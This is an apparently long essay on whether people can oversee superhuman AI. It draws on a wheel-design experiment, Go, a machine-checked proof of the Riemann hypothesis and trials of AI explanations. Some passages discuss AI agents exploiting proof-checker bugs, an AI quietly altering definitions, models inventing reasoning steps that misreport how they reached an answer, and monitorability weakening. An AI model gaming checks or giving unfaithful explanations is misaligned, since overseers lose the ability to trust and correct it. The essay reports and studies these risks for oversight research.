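People can also preserve and improve a technique without knowing why it works. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) examined and partly repeated an experiment without AI that other researchers had run in Lille, France. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the last two designs of the person before them and their results.

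Two things determined the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle made it easier to spin, and weights placed off-centre in the right direction gave it a better start. After their five attempts, the participants predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

In the 14 Lille chains that passed on only designs, the average speed of the final wheel rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. But the average score on the prediction test stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. Each person could keep what had worked and change it a little without learning why it worked.

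In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not make the wheels improve any faster. Many theories mentioned only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other. For example, people told to keep the weights near the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how unbalanced wheels performed.

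This suggests a risk in short explanations of AI decisions. If a system correctly tells a loan officer that income was the main reason for rejecting an application, the officer may start to watch income closely and stop looking at other things that matter. In the wheel experiment, the gain on one factor and the loss on the other roughly cancelled out. With many factors, an explanation that mentioned only one could leave the officer worse at judging applications than no explanation at all.

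The conclusion that the participants' understanding didn't improve is open to dispute. Högberg and colleagues ran their version with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg, all of whom also passed on theories. They scored each theory from 0 to 4 for how correctly it described the two factors. These scores rose over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Results on the prediction test were unrelated to theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels after they had practised building them. They also report that a group in Lyon concluded from its own version that technical reasoning does matter for improving the wheel.

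The rising theory scores don't establish that people understood more, because each person had read the previous person's theory and could copy the correct parts. They may have gained what Cohen and Levinthal warned about, knowledge in name only, since the Gothenburg participants who wrote good theories were no better at predicting which of two wheels would win.

The feature that Högberg and colleagues see as a flaw in the prediction test makes the test more relevant to oversight, because overseers usually judge designs that someone else produced. If practice in building good wheels doesn't help people judge other wheels, teaching overseers to reproduce an AI system's work may not teach them to evaluate it.

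### What imitation is worth to an overseer

According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, groups can keep improving a technique as long as people selectively copy successful solutions, even if they are wrong about why the solutions work. An overseer who has learned an AI system's methods by imitation may be able to take over some of its routine work if the system breaks down. This is the least demanding of the three kinds of successful oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

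Imitation is less useful when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses communities that have prepared manioc, a root vegetable, the same way for generations without knowing why several of the steps are necessary. The method works as long as conditions stay the same, but if a usual material runs out, a cook who doesn't know what a step is for can't tell whether a substitute will do.

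Neither experiment with machine discoveries tested whether people would notice such a change. AlphaZero's concept applied to every puzzle in the grandmasters' final round. In the network game, Brinkmann and colleagues removed the networks in which avoiding losses would have scored higher than seeking them, about 9% of those generated, so someone who always took the losses without thinking would never have met an exception. Researchers could test whether people notice exceptions by mixing in positions that look suitable for AlphaZero's plan but where the plan loses.

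An imitator can still catch some failures. A player who has learned to accept three losses would notice if a machine took the losses and then never moved on to the links worth 400 points, even without knowing how the network was built. This helps with departures from the system's usual behaviour, but not with a mistake it makes every time.

Imitation could even make those mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a grandmaster checks AlphaZero's moves and, after years of study, would choose the same move in every position. The grandmaster would score perfectly by the chess trial's standard, but would also approve every blunder because they would have played it too. A weaker player who had learned chess another way would raise many false alarms, but might occasionally object to a move that really was bad.

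## Field evidence from Go and mathematics

The four grandmasters had a single round of lessons in AlphaZero's ideas, whereas professional Go players have been exposed to machines stronger than themselves for ten years. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians received AI proofs of several problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Neither case has a control group, but both show what experts do with superhuman results when they have strong reasons to learn from them.

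### What Go players took from the machines

In Go, a "shoulder hit" is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn from a young age to play it only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth line on move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, as recalling that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. According to Silver, players now consider the move reasonable, and it has become part of what they know about the game.

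Silver also describes a change in joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. During its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by playing against itself, rediscovered the joseki that people play. It then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals study these new sequences, which Silver says have become the norm in top competitions.

The program had learned what human players knew before it surpassed them, so many of its new sequences were probably variations on ones that players already knew. In Nooteboom and colleagues' terms, the cognitive distance was small. A system that developed its ideas differently might be much harder to learn from.

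Silver helped build these programs and is describing his own field's success, but there is also quantitative evidence. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. Human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions.

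This is good evidence that professionals play better than they used to, but it doesn't show how much they understand. A move counts as novel whether the player worked it out or memorised it from a program. Some of the improvement could easily be memory, because players can learn joseki by heart. The measure of quality has the same weakness as the scoring in the chess trial, because players score higher for agreeing with a program.

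Researchers could also use joseki to tell copying from understanding. Whether a corner sequence is right depends on the stones elsewhere on the board, so a player who doesn't know what the sequence is for will sometimes play it at the wrong time. As with AlphaZero's plans in chess, researchers could collect positions where a popular AI sequence fails and see whether professionals avoid it. They could also ask the players to explain their choices before seeing the program's.

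Go players get quick feedback that many overseers lack. If a professional misunderstands a new idea, the opponent usually exploits the mistake within the hour, and the professional can try again the next day.

### The Riemann hypothesis, day by day

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an accessible version. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n never differs from the number this predicts by much more than the square root of n. Up to a million, for example, the prediction is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498. The difference of 129 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

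Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. The announcement's timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Alpöge writes that he supplied the plan of combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

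On 20 November he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page announcement but no paper. He said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. The following Monday he admitted that this figure was a joke and the real length was 60,000 pages, according to Landymore. He added that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway and most of the material was probably unnecessary.

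On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. Human experts check Mathlib, which is Lean's main library of mathematics. On the same day Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, released the first draft of a guide to the argument, and a longer one followed a day later. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

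Verification was therefore complete within about a day of the release, but mathematicians had barely begun to understand the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and prominent user of Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### The four checks

Eight days before the release, in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof.

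**Is the formal statement the right one?** Buzzard gives a faulty formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. It looks correct, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may have an easy proof. This question was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

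Even checking whether a proof's code compiles can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could make no claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof successfully.

An AI could have changed a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines of code so that the final theorem no longer meant what it seemed to mean. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

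Every Lean proof must pass a small core program called the kernel, and a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry about AI agents exploiting a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He hadn't seen an agent try this unprompted. He had just written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The communities ran con-leche, Lean's own kernel and several other checkers on the Riemann proof. They used an exported copy with no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

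None of these checks relies on Claude's honesty or on anyone's impression of its work, so they would have caught a deliberate fraud as well as an honest mistake. An overseer who reads an AI system's explanation lacks this protection, because the system that might be wrong or dishonest also wrote the explanation.

People could also carry out the checks without following any step of the proof. They did have to understand what the Riemann hypothesis states and how it is expressed in Lean, which number theorists had done before Claude began.

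Even this smaller task can be hard. Axiom Math's computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those for the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. According to the Xena post, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right is that the code proves it. This makes some sense, because a careless error in a definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But it means relying on the machine's proof to confirm that people stated the theorem correctly.

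Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could have wrongly assumed that the code proved the theorem.

Checking a formal proof also doesn't verify a written explanation of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof together, and their paper shows that the two don't correspond. An overseer who finds the written argument convincing and then learns that Lean has verified "the proof" may wrongly conclude that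 Lean has verified the written argument.

### Trying to read it

The proof's outline was fairly easy to recover. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links each to the Lean code. It describes one very hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem.

The easier steps go roughly as follows. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how the primes are spread. Each zero produces a kind of wave in the primes, and if the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like x to the power β. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have real part ½. The hard estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below about x to the power ½ throughout long ranges of x, however far out one goes. A zero with a larger real part would make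 the sums exceed that bound somewhere in those ranges, so there can't be one. The relevant zeros are symmetrical about the line at ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate. According to Alpöge's announcement, Claude's decisive suggestion involved theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed chaining together about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Specialists already knew the operation, but Alpöge found the idea of using so many astonishing.

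*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows how far a human-readable version of the proof had got. It describes the 265-page draft of 22 November, which Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. The draft covers only the original Riemann hypothesis and tries to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

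The Lean proof is complete, so the thirteen gaps cast no doubt on the theorem. But at each gap, a reader of the draft still has to rely on the machine, and the gaps fall where the proof is most original. A reader could follow every step in 265 pages and still not learn why the hard part is true.

The shortened Lean proof comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. At one line per minute for eight hours every day, a person would need about 97 years to study the original, 20 months for the readable edition and five months for the compact one. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts that AI will soon produce proofs too intricate for anyone to fathom in a lifetime. Judged by length alone, the original Riemann proof fit that description, but a shortened version was available five days later.

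Alpöge had expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and it did become much shorter. The length of a machine's first explanation can therefore be a poor guide to how long the explanation needs to be. An overseer who receives an explanation too long to follow should ask for a shorter one before concluding that nobody could understand it.

But the readable edition is four times as long as the compact one. Past a certain point, cutting lines also removes things that help the reader, such as intermediate steps and names for recurring ideas. Neither edition is an explanation, and passing the checks on 26 November shows only that the shorter proofs are also correct.

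### What makes an AI proof understandable

The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out on the day of the Riemann announcement that other proofs made with AI have been easier to follow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge had worked on all three with heavy use of AI, and all three had Lean proofs. The result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came with a human-readable paper, so a machine-checked result can be readable. Tao ranked the Riemann proof last, behind the Navier–Stokes result, whose paper was technically readable but still needed proper writing.

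The second of these results suggests that a familiar strategy helps readers follow a proof even when the writing is poor. The Navier–Stokes proof first builds an approximate solution by computer and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had thought a proof might work this way, so Tao could describe the approach at once, even though the paper wasn't finished. In terms of the model by Truong and colleagues, the readers already had several good starting points.

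Unfamiliar concepts don't seem to be the main obstacle to understanding the Riemann proof so far. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of two large modern areas of number theory. Torres reports that another number theorist, Filippo Nuccio, described it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. These are human ideas, but probably no one person has mastered all of them. If H in the notation of Schut and colleagues means everything that any human knows, then H already contained most of the ideas in the proof but not the way Claude combined them.

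This should make the proof easier to learn than one built on alien concepts. Specialists could divide it by field, as physicists did with the discovery of the Higgs boson.

A proof's length also depends partly on what the reader already knows. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a library of shared definitions and theorems. Material already in the library doesn't count toward that size. Suppose a proof uses the same 100-line construction 50 times. Writing out the construction each time takes 5,000 lines. Defining it once and then referring to it by name takes about 150 lines, 100 for the definition and 50 for the references. A reader who already knows the construction needs only the 50 references.

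Letovsky, who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how programmers understand code, points out that an AI may make a proof longer by failing to introduce such definitions. This might explain some of the original Riemann proof's length. Under his measure, the same proof can also be short for one reader and long for another. The measure doesn't explain why the readable edition is longer than the compact one, so size can't be the only thing that determines how readable a proof is.

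Finding the right definitions can be the hardest part of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that one of his own best results was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and devising the concepts needed to express it simply. Other mathematicians later took up those concepts, which appear in a 700-page book. Bessis accepts that research isn't always like this. But if the Riemann proof needs new concepts before it becomes simple, careful line-by-line reading isn't guaranteed to produce them.

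Human effort matters too, but it has to go into the explanation. Three mathematicians wrote the readable Euler paper, with a lot of help from AI. According to Torres's summary of a Quanta report, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the Riemann proof, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. But Alpöge's effort went into finding the proof, which arrived with no readable account. Effort may not be what made the Euler result easier to follow, though, because people are more willing to write up a short proof that uses ideas they know. Three results are too few to separate the effects of length, familiarity and effort.

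AI can do some of that work, but Tao's lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes its record at explaining proofs as decidedly mixed, though he expects it to improve considerably. He also warns that too much polishing can remove difficulties that readers benefit from, making a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". An overseer who reads such a text easily could wrongly think they understand it. Testing them on new cases, as in the final round of the grandmaster study, would show whether they do.

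An earlier paper, *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), suggests a more modest approach that may suit overseers better. Mathematicians could replace the common phrase "the proof is left to the reader" with a request to a language model, which would write out the missing step in both a readable and a computer-checkable form. Specialists could then skip steps that newcomers need in full, so one text could serve readers with very different backgrounds.

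### The dispute over unintelligible proofs

Four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that AI had not really solved the problem. In their view, a genuine solution needs both a logical proof and an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, discuss, connect with what they already know and use in further work.

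For most of history, the distinction between having a correct proof and understanding it made little practical difference, because no mathematician could have written an enormously complicated logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. With AI, a correct proof no longer implies that somebody understands it.

They are equally critical of arguments that provide ideas without certainty. One of their examples is William Thurston's celebrated theorem about three-dimensional spaces. Critics complained that his insights, published without complete proofs, had become an obstacle to others in the field. In a similar case, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

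In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede apply their argument to the new result. They add that although mathematicians often rely on each other's theorems, anyone with enough skill can in principle check a proof alone. This gives them a reason to believe the result that doesn't depend on someone else's word. Nobody can check 17 million lines of code alone, so a mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis today is trusting a set of programs and the people who ran them.

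But that trust is unusually well founded. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, some checkers come with proofs of their own reliability, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the tests. Aaronson noted at the time of the announcement that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. Human checking of a long proof can easily be less reliable. The result is therefore not empty, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, and every theorem that assumed it now stands without that assumption.

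*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) makes the narrower, more easily defended claim that formal correctness alone isn't enough to give a proof value as a source of knowledge. It grants that some formal proofs may provide a different kind of understanding from the one mathematicians usually seek, as the logician Jeremy Avigad has suggested. For example, a formal proof records exactly which assumptions each step uses, which a readable paper may leave vague.

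Bessis examines what the mathematics profession rewards. He distinguishes "official math", the formal system of axioms and theorems, from "secret math", the human work of building intuition. Universities give the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and little credit for good definitions or clear explanations. This worked tolerably well while proving a hard theorem required deep understanding. If AI can produce theorems without human understanding, the profession will be rewarding work that machines can do in bulk, while the work people most need goes unrewarded. An AI company could make the same mistake by promoting reviewers for the number of decisions they approve.

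Machines are trained under a similar incentive. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* argues that their training doesn't favour readable proofs over unreadable ones, because the main reward comes from the proof checker. This plausibly explains why AI proofs are difficult, but the incentive could change. The readable edition shows that people who want a more legible proof can get one, and developers could also reward legibility during training. They would first have to measure it, and readers' approval is an unreliable measure if polished text can please people without teaching them anything.

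Many mathematicians reply that digestion comes later. Tao expects it to take some time and adds that, in this case, mathematicians can at least ask a human author for help. Aaronson thinks people will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a thought experiment by Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who imagines a library containing every possible proof, so that no human could contribute a new one. He believes mathematicians would be thrilled and would get straight to work, because their job would still be to understand things.

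This reply is convincing as a defence of mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and no serious harm will come if people take until 2035 to understand why it is true. The reply also fits the early evidence, since a few people and an AI removed over 98% of the code in five days. De Toffoli and Duede could accept all this and still say that the problem won't be fully solved until the digestion is done, so part of the dispute is about what "solve" means.

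For oversight, the delay matters more. OpenAI's release in October alone contained 722 papers. If new results arrive faster than people can digest them, the backlog grows, and so does the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe. Mathematicians can choose the most interesting results and leave the rest in Litt's library, but an overseer can't ignore a decision because it is uninteresting. In a lecture passage that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting it. That change might shorten the delay, but an overseer would still have to approve actions before understanding them.

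### Questions without a proof assistant

Mathematicians can wait to understand a proof because they can already verify it, which overseers in most other fields can't do with the claims they have to judge. Lean can check a claim only after someone has written it in a formal language and made every assumption explicit. "This drug is safe for pregnant women" can't be checked this way. A government could formalise a model of its electricity demand and use Lean to check that an energy plan meets the demand in every year of the model, but it would need other evidence that the model describes the country.

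Some parts of ordinary oversight have suitable formal statements. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never write data outside the memory assigned to it. But somebody must decide whether that property is the one that matters, because a verified program can still do the wrong thing if its developers forgot to rule it out. This is Buzzard's question about the formal statement again, and outside mathematics a vetted library rarely contains the answer.

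Without a mechanical check, even experts with ideal preparation can struggle to assess AI proofs. In First Proof, a test described in Scientific American, 11 mathematicians challenged AI systems to prove ten intermediate results from their own unpublished papers. The mathematicians knew the concepts and had already proved every result. Together, the systems solved about eight of the ten, but they also produced thousands of pages of what Litt called garbage. They overstated the published theorems they cited, and their proofs contained crucial mistakes hidden deep in tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would have made such errors.

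AI systems have improved greatly since that test, so they probably make fewer of these errors, but the errors may not have become easier to spot to the same degree. Correct use of advanced terms and a careful tone are better signs of competence in a person than in an AI system, and mistakes could be harder to find when they are rarer and the text is more fluent.

AI can also help people find problems in a mathematical draft. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading Masullo's human-written draft for months before Vakil posted it. Within hours of the posting, readers using AI models reported problems. Someone still had to judge whether each reported problem was real, but examining a particular step is a much smaller task than searching all 940 pages.

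## Experiments on AI explanations and the people who judge by them

Outside mathematics, an overseer usually has no proof checker and has to rely partly on the AI system's own explanation. That explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer, or it may make a wrong answer look right. Researchers have studied the first problem by looking inside models, and the second in trials with thousands of people.

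### Whether the explanation reports what the model did

When someone asks Anthropic's model Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. The model then combined the two. For example, if the estimate is "between 88 and 97" and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

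Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating, so it need not have been hiding anything. Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, like the knowledge behind the varnish on a Stradivarius.

Claude's explanation misreports how it got the answer, but it still justifies the answer, because anyone who follows the steps will get 95. Like the forced checkmate that justifies a queen sacrifice, it is enough for approving the answer but not for predicting the model's mistakes. A reader of the explanation would look for errors like forgetting to carry the one, which gives 85. If the model's rough estimate were ten too high, it would answer 105, and the reader could not have predicted that error from the explanation.

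The model's justifications were also worthless in other cases. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no evidence that it had done. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. An overseer who mentions their own guess might therefore get an invented argument for it.

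Overseers can't routinely check explanations by tracing. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Overseers can more easily read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers also expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

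### Counting the errors that get through

Even a true report helps only if people judge better with it than without it. "Better" needs a careful definition, as this invented example shows. An AI system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. Without explanations, the overseer accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

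| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 770 | 875 |

A trial that counted correct decisions would show a large improvement, from 77% to 87.5%. Yet the overseer accepts 30 more wrong answers, and an accepted answer is now less likely to be right. The overseer has only become more willing to accept answers, which raises the share of correct decisions when most answers are right.

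The explanations led people to accept 135 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, so they do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times worse than rejecting a right one. That could easily be true when judging a drug's safety, but probably not when choosing a film.

The odds that an accepted answer is right are:

(right answers ÷ wrong answers) × (acceptance rate for right ones ÷ acceptance rate for wrong ones)

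The first ratio is 9 in both columns. The second falls from 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 to 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.2. This second ratio measures how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever the system's accuracy. An explanation makes acceptance more reliable only if it raises the second ratio.

### What the pooled trials show

The largest reviews mostly measure average performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

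The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one study, people classifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The same researchers then used the same kind of interface, and an AI that was also 73% accurate, to detect fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. People overseeing a superhuman system are always worse at the task than the system.

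An overseer who lowers the average score can still be useful. Someone who wrongly rejects ten good treatments but stops one lethal one reduces the number of correct decisions and may still save lives. Most trials don't weight errors by the harm they do, so they provide little evidence on whether overseers help in this way.

The same researchers have since built a version of the review that AI agents run and update. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, human–AI teams did better than people alone, here by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone, here by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

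This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because studies that provide explanations may also differ in other ways. The invented example suggests another reason for caution. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand the explanation.

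A fairer test compares AI advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled such trials, with 7,706 participants, and found that explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be a little over one point. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the most important inputs, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the answer.

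These reviews don't test what happens when the reader lacks a concept. The 2024 review included only experiments that also measured people working without AI, so people could at least attempt every task. For example, someone who misjudges whether a hotel review is fake still knows what a fake review is.

### Two recent trials that disagree

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to find people who couldn't check an AI's answers themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an AI's answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

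One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The last column divides the first rate by the second, as in the formula above.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
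| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their results don't quite support this. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, and every kind of explanation raised the ratio. Each rate is also based on roughly 100 judgements, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is only about one standard error. Arguing both sides looks promising, but this trial can't establish that it works.

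More reliably, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. They knew some school science but not enough for these problems, so some of them probably lacked concepts that the explanations used. This trial is therefore the closest of the human trials to the overseer's problem. On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they correctly judged 46.7% of the answers with no explanation and 58.9% with the full reasoning. Guessing would give 50%.

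Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a much better result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from an AI that was right on six. Those who saw only the AI's answer were correct on 62.5% of the questions it got right and 27.5% of those it got wrong. With an AI-written explanation, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%, so these readers were not just deferring to it. Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

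The logic questions may have been well suited to explanations because everything the reader needs is on the page. The reader can look back to check whether the AI misread a premise, whereas someone reading a physics solution may have no way of telling whether a formula applies. The participants in the LSAT study had the information and concepts they needed, and lacked only the time or patience to work through the question unaided. Even so, they failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

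That can't be the whole reason, though, because Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. These contain everything the solver needs too, but explanations didn't improve accuracy. The explanations may have been worse, since they came from an older model than those for the logic questions, or words may be a poor way to explain a picture.

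### Feeling helped

The visual puzzles also showed that an explanation can raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy. In the first version of that study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence at those stages, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61, and 3.81.

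The exam trial showed a similar pattern. When participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the trial were right, and they judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged 66.7% correctly. Part of this difference may come from the problems, since muddled reasoning is sometimes a sign of a wrong answer. Still, an overseer's report that an explanation was useful does not guarantee a sound decision.

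Participants were no better at telling where an explanation came from. When asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they said yes most often, 83% of the time, for the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards. They said yes only 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning that the answering model had produced on the way to its answer.

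In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related mistake, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of these worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower than before. The illusion was weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures and the plots of films.

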